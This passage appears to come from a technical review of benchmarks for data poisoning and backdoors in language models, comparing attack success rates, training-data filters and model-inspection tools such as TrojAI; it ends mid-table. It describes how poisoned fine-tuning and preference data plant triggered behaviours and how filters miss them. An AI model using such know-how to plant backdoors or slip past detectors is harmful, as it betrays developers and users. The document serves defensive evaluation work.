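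None of these tests includes a poetry task, so the planted behaviour could not appear. Adding a few poems would not have helped much. If 1% of a test's questions came from the attacked task and the poison made the model fail all of them, the total score would fall by at most one point, and ordinary fine-tuning can easily shift it by as much. A grader might not deduct anything for a planted year, since it doesn't normally make a poem wrong.

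The researchers ran these tests on only one version of the attack per model, which used a fixed year with five mentions. This was one of the stronger versions, so the result probably holds for the others, but it does not extend to every kind of poisoning. Hughes and colleagues report that some of their backdoored models deviated strongly on a test of truthfulness.

### Comparing four benchmarks

The designs of *PoisonForge* and three other benchmarks differ in ways that make their headline rates hard to compare.

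| | *PoisonForge* | *PoisonBench* | *BackdoorLLM* | *ELBA-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack enters | Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Fine-tuning data, edited weights, internal activations or prompts | Fine-tuning, prompts or retrieved documents |
| Trigger | None | A phrase added to the prompt | Words, phrases or topics | Words, phrases or topics |
| What varies most | Planted word, output length, task, model | Model, planted topic, damaged quality | Attack, attacker's goal, model | Attack, task, model |
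| Mainly held fixed | 10 poisoned examples, training method | 3% or 5% poison, one default trigger | Learning rate, batch size and passes through the data | Software and metrics |
| Models | 12 open models, 2–32 billion parameters | 22 open models, 0.5–32 billion parameters | GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Mostly Llama and Vicuna, plus GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 |
| Comparison model | Original model | Matched clean control | Original model | No baseline ASR in the main results |
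| Defences | None | Four, on two models | Seven, mainly on one model | None |

*PoisonBench* has the most careful definition of success. Fu and colleagues train a matched clean control for each model and compute

$$\mathrm{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}$$

where $f_{\text{trigger}}$ is the share of the poisoned model's answers that mention the planted topic when the trigger is present, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the share for the control. On 8,552 test prompts, poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 7,397 times and its control 36 times, so attack success was 86.1%. The control makes little difference in this case because clean models rarely mention the planted topics.

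They also compare the poisoned model's behaviour without the trigger to the control's. The two usually differed by less than 2 percentage points. Llama-2-13B was an exception, since its poisoned version mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of answers without the trigger and 25% with it.

The roughly 4,800 poisoned pairs made up 3% of one dataset. Average attack success over four planted topics ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. The topic mattered almost as much as the model. For Llama-3-8B, attack success was 86.1% for Trump and 5.6% for Tesla. When Fu and colleagues replaced the default trigger, an ordinary question, with other words and phrases, Llama-3-8B's rate for Tesla varied from 5.1% to 96.6%. A low score under the default trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model resists poisoning.

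Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less vulnerable in another, and Sun and colleagues also found no significant relationship between size and attack success rate. Bowen and colleagues had found that larger models usually learn more of the planted behaviour, with fewer exceptions among their 24 models than one would expect from these two benchmarks.

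Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, with $f$ the share of answers that mention it and $r$ the poisoned share, the fit is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

The fitted formula gives a rate of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change behaviour, but for this model and topic, their formula gives practically the same rate at 0.1% poison, about 160 poisoned pairs, as with none. Their fit for Trump on the same model is much looser and predicts an impossible rate of 189% at 3%, so neither formula should be used far from the measured points.

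Attack success also depends on which stage of training is poisoned. With the same four topics, poisoning the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training raised the average attack success rate from 42.5% to 95.3% for Llama-3-8B, and from 3.6% to 86.4% for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. Fu and colleagues suggest that such uniformly high rates are less useful for comparing models, which is true, but a developer who trains on outside data at both stages should plan for the higher rate.

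Poisoning can also make triggered answers worse in ways the attacker did not choose. Fu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers. Clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of the comparisons on helpfulness, and the version poisoned to mention Trump won 26%. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, so differences of under about 13 points could easily be chance. Phi-2's apparent 12-point improvement after being poisoned to mention Tesla is probably chance.

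Their defence tests are limited in a similar way. A filter that kept only the highest-scoring 10% of the preference data reduced the drop in Llama-3-8B's helpfulness from 48 points to 8. Training a model on a random 10% would have shown how much of this benefit came from having fewer poisoned pairs.

### The same attacks with different results

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used some of the same attacks on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rates with the trigger were far apart:

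| Task | Attack | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | BadNets | 100% | 51.5% |
| Sentiment classification | VPI | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Harmful requests | BadNets | 87.9% | 44.0% |
| Harmful requests | VPI | 81.8% | 14.8% |

The attack names refer to general methods, and the two teams may have used different triggers, amounts of poison, test prompts or scoring rules. But a reader who knows only the attack's name and the model could misjudge the score by more than 60 points.

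The 51.5% may not show that Liu and colleagues' BadNets attack worked. Li and colleagues' unpoisoned models gave the attacker's label to between 51% and 57% of the triggered reviews, presumably because about half of the reviews would get that label without an attack. If Liu and colleagues' test set was balanced in the same way, their attack had almost no effect.

Attacks that do well on classification can do badly on free text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one attack with an optimised trigger had a success rate of about 99% on topic classification with Llama-2-7B, but 27.5% on harmful requests. Another attack, with a longer trigger, reached 87% on those requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that no type of trigger works best everywhere.

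Li and colleagues found similar variation between goals. On Llama-2-7B, their five attacks averaged 84% for jailbreaking and 33% for steering the tone of an answer. Results on the steering task ranged from 5% to 65%.

The benchmark also includes an attack that doesn't alter training data but plants a false reasoning step through the examples in a prompt. Its success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. On a set of maths problems, the planted step appeared in 82.5% of Llama-2-7B's answers, but the model reached the attacker's intended final answer in only 8.6%. The first figure may satisfy an attacker who just wants wrong answers, but not one who needs a particular answer.

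The published results of both benchmarks contain errors. In Li and colleagues' defence tests, the jailbreaking rates listed for the undefended model average 96.1% and are identical to the sentiment classification rates in their attack tests. The jailbreaking rates in the attack tests average 84.2%. Because of the incorrect 96.1% baseline, every defence seems to lower the success rate by at least 10 points. Compared with the correct baseline of 84.2%, fine-tuning, pruning and three other defences changed the rate by less than 2 points, and only a defence called CleanGen clearly helped, lowering it to 42.2%. The researchers remark that some defences raised the rate, which is consistent only with the lower baseline. They also list an average of 92.1% for an attack goal whose five rates average 84.1%.

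In *ELBA-Bench*, all 12 question-answering results for Vicuna-13B are identical to those for Vicuna-33B. Two different models are unlikely to match on every figure, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The matching results are for attacks through prompts and retrieved documents, and don't affect the fine-tuning results.

An average over all the attacks in *BackdoorLLM* or *ELBA-Bench* would not measure training-data security. Three of the eight attacks in *BackdoorLLM* change the model's weights, its internal activations or the prompt. Five of the 12 in *ELBA-Bench* work without any fine-tuning, and for the other seven Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can modify the model's parameters during fine-tuning. That attacker is much stronger than the one in *PoisonForge*, who can only add examples.

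### Older models and partial reruns

Developers have replaced nearly all of the models in these benchmarks with newer ones. The most recent are the two Qwen-3 models in *PoisonForge*, from 2025. The models in the other three benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and Li and colleagues include GPT-2, from 2019. Rates measured on these models are not reliable estimates for a current model, particularly for jailbreaking, where the result depends heavily on how often the model already refuses.

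*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapts the preference-training procedure of *PoisonBench*, poisoning 10% of the pairs so that a trigger related to AI makes the model speak negatively about AI. On both models it tried, poisoning raised the ASR on new prompts, while the models still improved on an ordinary preference benchmark. This supports the general finding that preference data can carry a backdoor, but it doesn't check the rates in *PoisonBench*, because the share of poison, the trigger and the planted behaviour are different. It is unclear whether anyone has rerun the full benchmarks on current models.

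### What the four benchmarks leave out

None of the four poisons pre-training data. Liu and colleagues exclude it because they argue that attackers would struggle to reach it. That argument is weaker than it seems, given Carlini and colleagues' work on buying expired domains that datasets link to, and Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

The benchmarks mostly use short outputs. In one of the two datasets in *PoisonBench*, the preferred answers average 57 words. *PoisonForge* tests outputs of up to 1,000 words, but attacks at that length can succeed more often than its low attack success rate suggests. When Sun and colleagues changed how they built the poisoned examples, the rate for 1,000-word poems with a planted year rose from 13.2% to 45.6% on one model. A developer whose model writes long reports would need a separate test with poison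 designed for long text.

None of them tests agents that run commands or use other software. *SilentCall* and the study by Hu and colleagues do, but each uses its own attack and training procedure. Scoring an agent also raises different questions, because a harmful command can appear once among many harmless actions and the written answer may not mention it.

Very small poisoning budgets are the least tested. Sun and colleagues usually used a budget of 1% and tried only one other, 2%. Fu and colleagues went down to 0.01%, about 16 preference pairs, but fitted their curves for only two planted topics on three models. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest pre-training run was more than 60 times smaller than 0.01%.

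## Scoring defences that filter training data

A filter deletes suspicious items from a dataset before training, and researchers can score it in two stages. In the detection stage, they run the filter on data with known poisoned items and count how many poisoned and clean items it removes. In the retraining stage, they train a victim model on the remaining data and measure its attack success rate (ASR) and clean utility. The detection stage takes much less computing, and some papers report only that stage.

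### Why recall doesn't predict the outcome

Three filters each removed at least half of the poison, with very different results:

| Test | Poison removed | ASR without the filter | ASR after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceGuard*, against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP | 91.3% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| GraCeFul, a rival filter tested in *GradSentry*, against a backdoor set off by a writing style | 89.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
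| A filter for high training loss, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) | 50% | 92.8% | 35.2% |

The first two filters had almost the same recall, but one left the attack intact and the other stopped it completely. The third missed half of the poison but still removed most of the effect. The rows differ in data, model and attack, so a developer could not have predicted the last column from recall alone.

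One reason is that many attacks need a minimum number of poisoned examples, so they don't weaken in proportion to the poison removed.

The clean data that a filter removes can also affect the ASR. In the ToxicTextCLIP test, the filter deleted 4.1% of the clean data along with the poison, and the ASR was 94.0%. When the researchers deleted only the poisoned items that the filter had found, the ASR was 79.0%. Some of the deleted clean items may have been counteracting the attack, although the gap could also come from differences between training runs. Deleting every poisoned item brought the ASR down to 1.6%, so the 9% of the poison that the filter missed was enough to keep most of the attack working.

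The retraining stage needs controls. A filter that deletes a lot of data might weaken an attack just by shrinking the dataset, so *TraceGuard* includes models trained after deleting the same number of items at random. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, random deletion left the ASR above 87%, while the filter cut it to 4.2%. Another useful control is a model trained on the data with exactly the poisoned items removed. On BadCLIP++, this model's clean performance was 94.1%, about the same as the 94.5% of the model trained on filtered data, so the loss of performance compared with the undefended model shouldn't be attributed to the filter.

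A low ASR after filtering is also little evidence that the filter works if the attack never worked. One of the 19 attacks in that study, CorruptEncoder, succeeded 0.02% of the time without a defence. The researchers rightly treat it as a control rather than a success for the filter.

### How filters decide

Most filters give each item a score and delete the items beyond some threshold. They differ in what the score measures.

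- Fluency and quality filters look at the text itself. They may use perplexity, a classifier trained to recognise good writing, or simple rules about length, punctuation and repetition.
- Loss filters train the model for a while and then rank the examples by loss, the model's remaining error on each one. Wrong answers are usually harder to learn, so mislabelled poison tends to have a high loss.
- Representation filters run each item through a model and compare the internal numbers that it produces. Poisoned items with the same trigger or target may stand out from the rest or form a tight group. Some filters use gradients instead, meaning the changes that an example would make to the model's weights.
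- Reviewer filters ask a language model to read each item and judge whether it belongs in the training set.

Any of these can score well for the wrong reason if the test data contains construction cues.

### A million examples, 250 of them poisoned

Suppose a developer has a million training examples, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The filter removes 225 poisoned examples and leaves 25. It also removes about 50,000 of the 999,750 clean examples, so fewer than one in 200 of the removed examples are poisoned.

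The share of removed items that really are poisoned is the filter's precision. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The attacker determines $\pi$, and the defender doesn't know it. The same filter can therefore look precise or wasteful depending on how much poison the benchmark's designers planted:

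| Poisoned examples in a million | Poison removed | Clean examples removed | Precision | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.025%) | 225 | about 50,000 | 0.45% | 25 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 (10%) | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 10,000 |

The filter still has some use, because deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed only about 13 of the 250 poisoned ones. But with precision this low, nobody can treat a flagged item as evidence of an attack, and checking 50,000 flagged items by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 21 working weeks.

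The harm from losing 50,000 clean examples depends on which ones they are. Losing a random 5% would rarely matter, but filters tend to pick out unusual items, and *TraceGuard* warns that unequal removal rates between sources could change the make-up of the data.

### What the remaining 25 can do

For the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training data, which failed even with 100 documents, the answer is probably nothing.

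Fine-tuning may be less forgiving. The curve that they fitted to their GPT-3.5-turbo results, applied to the 950,000 or so examples that remain after filtering, gives

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{950{,}000}\right)^{0.9^{25}} \approx 39\%$$

With all 250 poisoned examples, the curve gives almost 100%. The filter would therefore help a good deal but would not make the model safe. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extends the curve to almost ten times the size of the largest dataset behind it.

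The number an attack needs ranges from ten in *PoisonForge* to at least 750 in *SilentCall*, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can't conclude much from the number 25.

A filter with 99% recall can still leave enough poison to raise the attack success rate (ASR). In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of speech-command recognition, a few dozen poisoned recordings sharply raised the ASR, and removing 99% of the poison left 54. Over ten repetitions of the filtering, the ASR had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, about ten times that of ordinary accuracy. When the number of poisoned examples left is close to what the attack needs, a single retrained model is weak evidence of how well the filter works, so researchers should repeat the retraining stage.

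The figure of 25 is also correct only if 90% is the filter's recall on this attack. If 90% is an average over ten attacks, the filter may have caught every poisoned example in nine of them and none in the tenth. A developer who faces the tenth attack would then have all 250 poisoned examples in the training set. The poisoned examples in an attack usually share a feature that the attack depends on, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

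### Garbled text and fluent errors

Fluency and quality filters have some of the best and some of the worst results, depending on what the poison looks like.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, trained small language models from scratch on web text that contained planted passages. The method is meant to let a dataset's owner show that someone has trained a model on the dataset. The planted passages made up less than 0.005% of the text, and the models learned a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data. When the researchers ran an off-the-shelf quality classifier, it rated every planted passage as low quality.

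That is a recall of 100% with a tool that takes little compute, but the planted passages were jumbles of unrelated words, and the researchers had not tried to hide them. They also don't report how much ordinary text the classifier rates as low quality, and a classifier that rated all text as low quality would have had the same recall. They present perplexity, which averaged 8.6 for the planted text, as a second way to filter it out, but they give no figure for ordinary text, so it is unclear how well this filter would work.

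Poison that reads normally is much harder to filter out. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds web crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes, and its operators want the output to end up in AI training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. In the paper's test, the public filtering steps behind StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Scored as a poison detector, the filters have a recall of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.0%, which is barely better than deleting code at random.

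The same study covers crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The filters at first kept only 16.4% of the tarpits' text, but they kept 91.9% after a trivial change in punctuation. They were evidently responding to the text's format rather than its content. The filters were built to improve data quality, so developers shouldn't count on them for security. These figures measure only detection, not how much a model would learn from the faulty code.

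### When to measure the loss

The loss filter in the first table comes from an experiment by Wan and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, 100 of them mislabelled so that the model would classify any text mentioning a chosen phrase as positive. After two passes through the data, they ranked the examples by loss. Deleting the 6.3% with the highest loss, roughly 315 examples, removed half of the poisoned examples. The retrained model misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts that contained the phrase, down from 92.8%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0 points.

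The result depends heavily on when the loss is measured. After six passes of training, removing half of the poison would have required deleting 53.2% of the data, because the model had learned the poisoned examples too. Before fine-tuning, it would have required deleting 22.4%, because nearly all examples still had a high loss. Wan and colleagues could choose two passes because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender without that knowledge has no obvious way to choose when to measure.

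A later test seems at first to refute the method. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) examines an attack that makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. In the test, Llama-7B, an older open model, was fine-tuned on a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, no better than the roughly 50% that random deletion would have removed. About 52 poisoned examples remained among 5,000, so the poisoned share was still about 1%.

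Al Mamun and colleagues conjecture that models with safety training can already refuse, so they learn refusals easily and never have a high loss on them. This is plausible, but timing could also explain why the filter did poorly. Their model had trained for six passes, and in the original experiment the filter was just as poor after six passes, even though the poison had nothing to do with refusals. Repeating their test after two passes would show whether the kind of poison or the timing was responsible.

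No model was retrained on the filtered data. The 52 poisoned examples that passed the filter could plausibly still do damage, because a narrower version of the attack, which blocked a topic only in one context, reached a refusal rate of 73% on Llama-2-7B with 0.2% of the data poisoned. At that rate, a dataset the size of the one filtered here would contain about 20 poisoned examples.

Filtering out high-loss examples can also remove clean data and keep the poison. This would have happened on two of the tasks in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where the poisoned answers had lower losses than the clean ones.

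### Comparing items with their neighbours

The filter in *TraceGuard* uses ready-made image and text models to compare each item with similar ones. An item is suspicious if, for example, its picture resembles one group of items while its caption resembles another, or if it contains a phrase that recurs across very different pictures. The filter ranks the items on several such measures, picks out those near the top of more than one ranking, and automatically sets how much to delete.

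The researchers tested it on 19 poisoned datasets against three other filters:

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Det-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

TraceGuard's recall was at least 90% on every dataset, but its developers chose the tests and ran the rival filters, and no outside group seems to have repeated the comparison.

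The averages for the filters compared with TraceGuard also obscure differences between datasets. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, removed 36.5% of the poison on average, but it removed more than 93% in six datasets and less than 27% in the other thirteen. On ToxicTextCLIP, its recall was slightly higher than TraceGuard's, at 93.7% against 91.3%. CLIPScore would be a good filter for a developer worried about one of those six attacks.

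After retraining, the attack success rate or its equivalent was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks and at most 10% for 17. The filtering sometimes reduced the model's clean performance too. On an attack called MP-Nav, it lowered the attack's score by 93.7 points and clean performance by 14.2 points.

TraceGuard looks less useful when poison is rare. In tests with varying amounts of BadCLIP++ poison, the filter missed the poison at all four shares below 5%. The 250 examples in the million-example case are only 0.025% of the data, a share 200 times smaller than 5%. On data without any poison, the filter still deleted 5–10% of the examples in single-source datasets and 20% of those in a mixed one. A developer whose data is probably clean would lose those examples with no benefit.

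*GradSentry* has the same problem with rarity in its main tests, where 10% of the data is poisoned. Its filter measures how widely each example's gradient is spread across directions, on the theory that a poisoned example pushes the model in more directions because it has to teach the trigger as well as the ordinary task. Across four question-answering datasets and four attacks, the filter found every poisoned example, and the ASR after retraining was 0% in all 16 cases.

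On the WebQA dataset, the published scores imply that 42–46% of the examples the defence deleted were clean, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly 8–10%. If 250 in a million examples were poisoned, the same detection and false-positive rates would mean that only about one in 350 deleted examples was poisoned.

On WebQA, the rival filter GraCeFul missed 10–11% of the poisoned examples but deleted almost no clean ones, and the ASR after retraining was also 0% for all four attacks. Its recall figures fit a total of 340 poisoned examples, so 35 to 39 of them probably got through without any effect. GradSentry is the better filter on this dataset by recall alone, but the two stop the attacks equally well, and GraCeFul deletes fewer clean examples.

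Filters can also fail when the data contains too little poison for them to learn what it looks like, or so much that it no longer looks unusual. GraCeFul sorts examples into groups and must decide which group is poisoned, and GradSentry argues that this can fail when poison is very scarce or in the majority. Researchers should therefore report results at several poisoning budgets, as BackdoorBench does, and include very small ones.

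### Language models as reviewers

A reviewer can catch only the poisoned examples that look wrong. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack in which someone contributes examples to a shared dataset to make the trained model leak other people's contributions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. The poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics questions and answers, and a language model that reviewed them for quality, safety and privacy caught 4.1%. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about the same as if it had flagged at random.

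Three detectors of unusual text did little better. Most versions found none of the poison. The best one looked only at the answers. It found 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of what it flagged was poisoned. The same detector found none when it looked only at the questions. The researchers set the threshold to flag 2% of the data because they knew about 2% was poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

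No model was retrained after filtering, but in another experiment, 50 poisoned examples caused about as much leakage as 100 or 200 in several settings. A filter that removed 39 of the 100 would therefore probably have left the attack nearly as strong.

Deleting more of the data that a filter flags does not always make a model safer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studies training data that accidentally weakens a model's safety. The researchers deleted between 0% and 40% of the data, retrained a small Llama model each time, and tested it with an automated prompt attack. The attack succeeded 38.0% of the time without filtering. When a language model reviewed the data, the lowest success rate was 35.0%, after deleting 10%. A gradient-based filter reduced the rate to 30.3% after deleting 20%, but the rate was 39.0% after deleting 40%.

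The researchers attribute this to each method eventually running out of harmful data to find. Each figure is a mean over three runs, and the unfiltered figure has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the other standard errors are similar, the reviewer's gain of three points could easily be chance, but the gradient filter's gain of almost eight is fairly convincing. The attack here works through the prompt, so these rates don't measure the ASR of planted poison.

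### Filters that know the attack

In the main tests by Draganov and colleagues, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned items, even when the defender had a description of the attack. A language model used as a reviewer caught 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned items without the description and 1.4% to 5.8% with it. The filters without the description flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the items in clean data, so their few detections were no better than false alarms. The same filters caught every poisoned item in an ordinary backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word.

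The retraining results matched the detection results, as models still tended to name the attacker's chosen favourite after every kind of filtering. On GPT-4.1, for example, one planted preference appeared in 80% of answers after a random tenth of the data was deleted and in 64% after the informed reviewer filtered the data. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

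An even stronger defender had a classifier trained on real examples of the poison for each possible target. After filtering with this classifier, the planted preference disappeared for one of the four targets and remained at 34–56% for the other three. This result is a generous upper limit on how well the tested filters could work.

In these main tests, every item in the dataset was poisoned, so, unlike in the million-example case, a filter with 90% recall would have had to throw away 90% of the dataset. It makes more sense for a developer in that position to decide whether to accept the whole dataset from its supplier, and a filter that judges items one at a time isn't designed to do that. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining filters with checks on where the data came from and with audits of the trained model.

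## Scoring tools that inspect trained models

A company that downloads a finished model without its training data can't filter that data, so it can only inspect the model. The same is true of an auditor who arrives after an attacker has deleted the poisoned data. Detection means deciding whether the model contains a backdoor, and trigger recovery means finding the input that activates it.

To test detection, designers train many models, some on clean data and some on poisoned data. They release some of the models with the answers so that researchers can develop detectors, and withhold the rest for scoring. A test of trigger recovery needs only poisoned models and a rule for comparing a proposed trigger with the planted one, but without clean models it can't measure how often a tool reports a trigger in a model that has none.

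As with filters, a detector's precision depends on how common poisoned models are. Benchmark designers usually plant a backdoor in about half of the models. If a detector flags 80% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones, about 94% of its alarms on such a collection would be correct. On a download site where one in 1,000 models had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

### The TrojAI programme

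The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programme's tests and public leaderboard. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained models, about half of them with a backdoor.

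The tests came in rounds, each with a new collection of models. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists image classifiers in 2020, then models that classify or summarize text, and later malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error. Large language models first appeared in 2024 and make up only 194 of the 19,264 models. The first image round released 1,000 models with answers and withheld 200. Some later rounds released one clean and one poisoned model, to see whether teams could build detectors that needed little adjustment.

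Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on its own machines, without network access, on models the teams had never seen. If the teams had received the models, they could have studied them by hand, and the scores would partly have measured that manual work. A team could still learn about the hidden models by submitting repeatedly and watching its score, so NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout models. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), several teams also met the target on the holdout models.

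The test team later looked more closely at detectors from the image round of February 2021. The detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, so they had partly learned the peculiarities of the released models. They did not do much better on the regular test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions don't seem to have leaked much about the test models. When the team ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models, several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others.

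### Changing the score

NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the detector states the probability that the model has a backdoor, and the penalty is

$$-\ln q$$

where $q$ is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. NIST averaged the penalty over all the models, and lower was better. A detector that answers 0.5 for every model scores 0.69.

Suppose a detector is right about 19 of 20 models and gives its answer a probability of 0.999999 every time. Its one mistake has a log loss of 13.8, so its average loss is 0.69, the same as for a detector that always answers 0.5. If the team limits every stated probability to between 0.05 and 0.95, the average falls to 0.20, although the yes-or-no answers stay the same. Teams soon learned to do this and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

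The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure, so overconfidence no longer affected the scores. But a company deciding whether to use a particular model still has to choose a threshold, and AUROC does not assess that choice.

### Clean models that look poisoned

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained classifier that always confuses two road signs can look much like one with a backdoor. Even good models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit. The test team therefore tried to train models that were accurate and hard to fool. This makes it clearer which test models have backdoors, but models on download sites are probably less accurate and easier to fool, so a detector may raise more false alarms there.

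Construction cues can also help detectors that inspect trained models. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a language model's internal values, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probe did well even at the model's input, before the model had computed anything, probably because it only recognised the trigger. When the researchers added a false trigger to the clean examples, the probe at the input did no better than chance. Deeper in the model it still worked, and its best AUROC averaged 0.935 with or without the false trigger. Adding a false trigger is a good control because it tests whether the probe detects more than the trigger's presence.

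### Two ways of finding a backdoor

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It worked best on small models and when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

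The way designers train the test models can favour one detection method. When the test team fine-tuned many models from the same public model, weight analysis became much easier, because a detector could compare each model with the shared starting point. The team therefore trained from scratch where practical, but it fine-tuned in every round with large language models. A good score for weight analysis in those rounds may depend on knowing the original model, which a defender won't always know.

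The second phase, which began in 2022, also covered removing a backdoor from a model. NIST scored repairs by what it calls fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here acc is accuracy on clean inputs, and a perfect repair scores 1. A defence that removes the backdoor but cuts accuracy from 94% to 10% scores 0.11 on fidelity but 0.58 on BackdoorBench's measure, so fidelity seems more sensible. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone.

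### Weak backdoors and unusual training settings

TrojAI included a backdoored model in a test set only if the backdoor worked well. In the first round with large language models, in April 2024, every trigger needed an attack success rate above 95%. Over the whole programme, the test team set aside 28,235 models that were surplus or fell short of its standards. A much weaker backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can use a trigger many times, so some of the rejected models make a useful extra test.

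In a question-answering round, the team ran every submitted detector on rejected models whose backdoors were weak. These backdoors were only slightly harder to detect, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their scores varied widely on models with weaker backdoors, and the lowest was close to chance.

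Both results in the language-model round are based on very few models. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the web page for the round, lists 12 test models with 7 billion parameters each, and the experiment on weak backdoors also used 12 models. If six of the 12 official models had a backdoor, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 would score a perfect 1.0 about one time in five, assuming its scores follow bell curves. A team that submits several versions is more likely to get a perfect score with at least one of them.

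Reese and colleagues warn that today's language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and attackers can use abstract ideas as triggers. Four perfect scores don't contradict this warning, because they come from tests on strong backdoors in one family of fairly small models.

Detectors' scores also depend on the settings used to train the test models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors that did well on a standard TrojAI set did worse when the test models had been trained outside its usual settings. In TrojAI's own analysis, many detectors coped with a change of model architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

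Designers should train test models under a wide range of settings, keep some of those settings out of the released models, and report recall separately for each group of settings. Suppose 90 of 100 poisoned test models come from the usual settings, where a detector catches 95%, and 10 come from unusual settings, where it catches 20%. The average recall is 87.5%, but the attacker chooses the settings, and an attacker who happens to use unusual ones has an 80% chance of getting past the detector.

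If benchmark designers leave out weak backdoors, readers can't tell whether a detector would miss them. If designers include them, they also need to report each model's attack success rate (ASR) so that readers can judge whether the missed backdoors would have done much harm.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the 2022 edition used image classifiers and drew at most 18 teams to its detection track. The 2023 edition used language models and asked teams to find the triggers themselves.

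On the competition platform CodaLab, the organisers describe a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all 100 targets and 200 of the triggers, and had to find the rest. They could make five submissions a day during development but only five in the whole final phase, which limited how much they could learn from their scores. The final phase also used a different model.

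The organisers scored each entry on recall and reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR). Recall here measures how closely the proposed triggers resemble the planted ones, not the share of poisoned items found. REASR measures how well the proposed triggers make the model produce the target text. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes the same two scores for a related competition on code-writing models.

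| Method | Similarity to the planted triggers | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences like the example triggers | 0.14 | not given |
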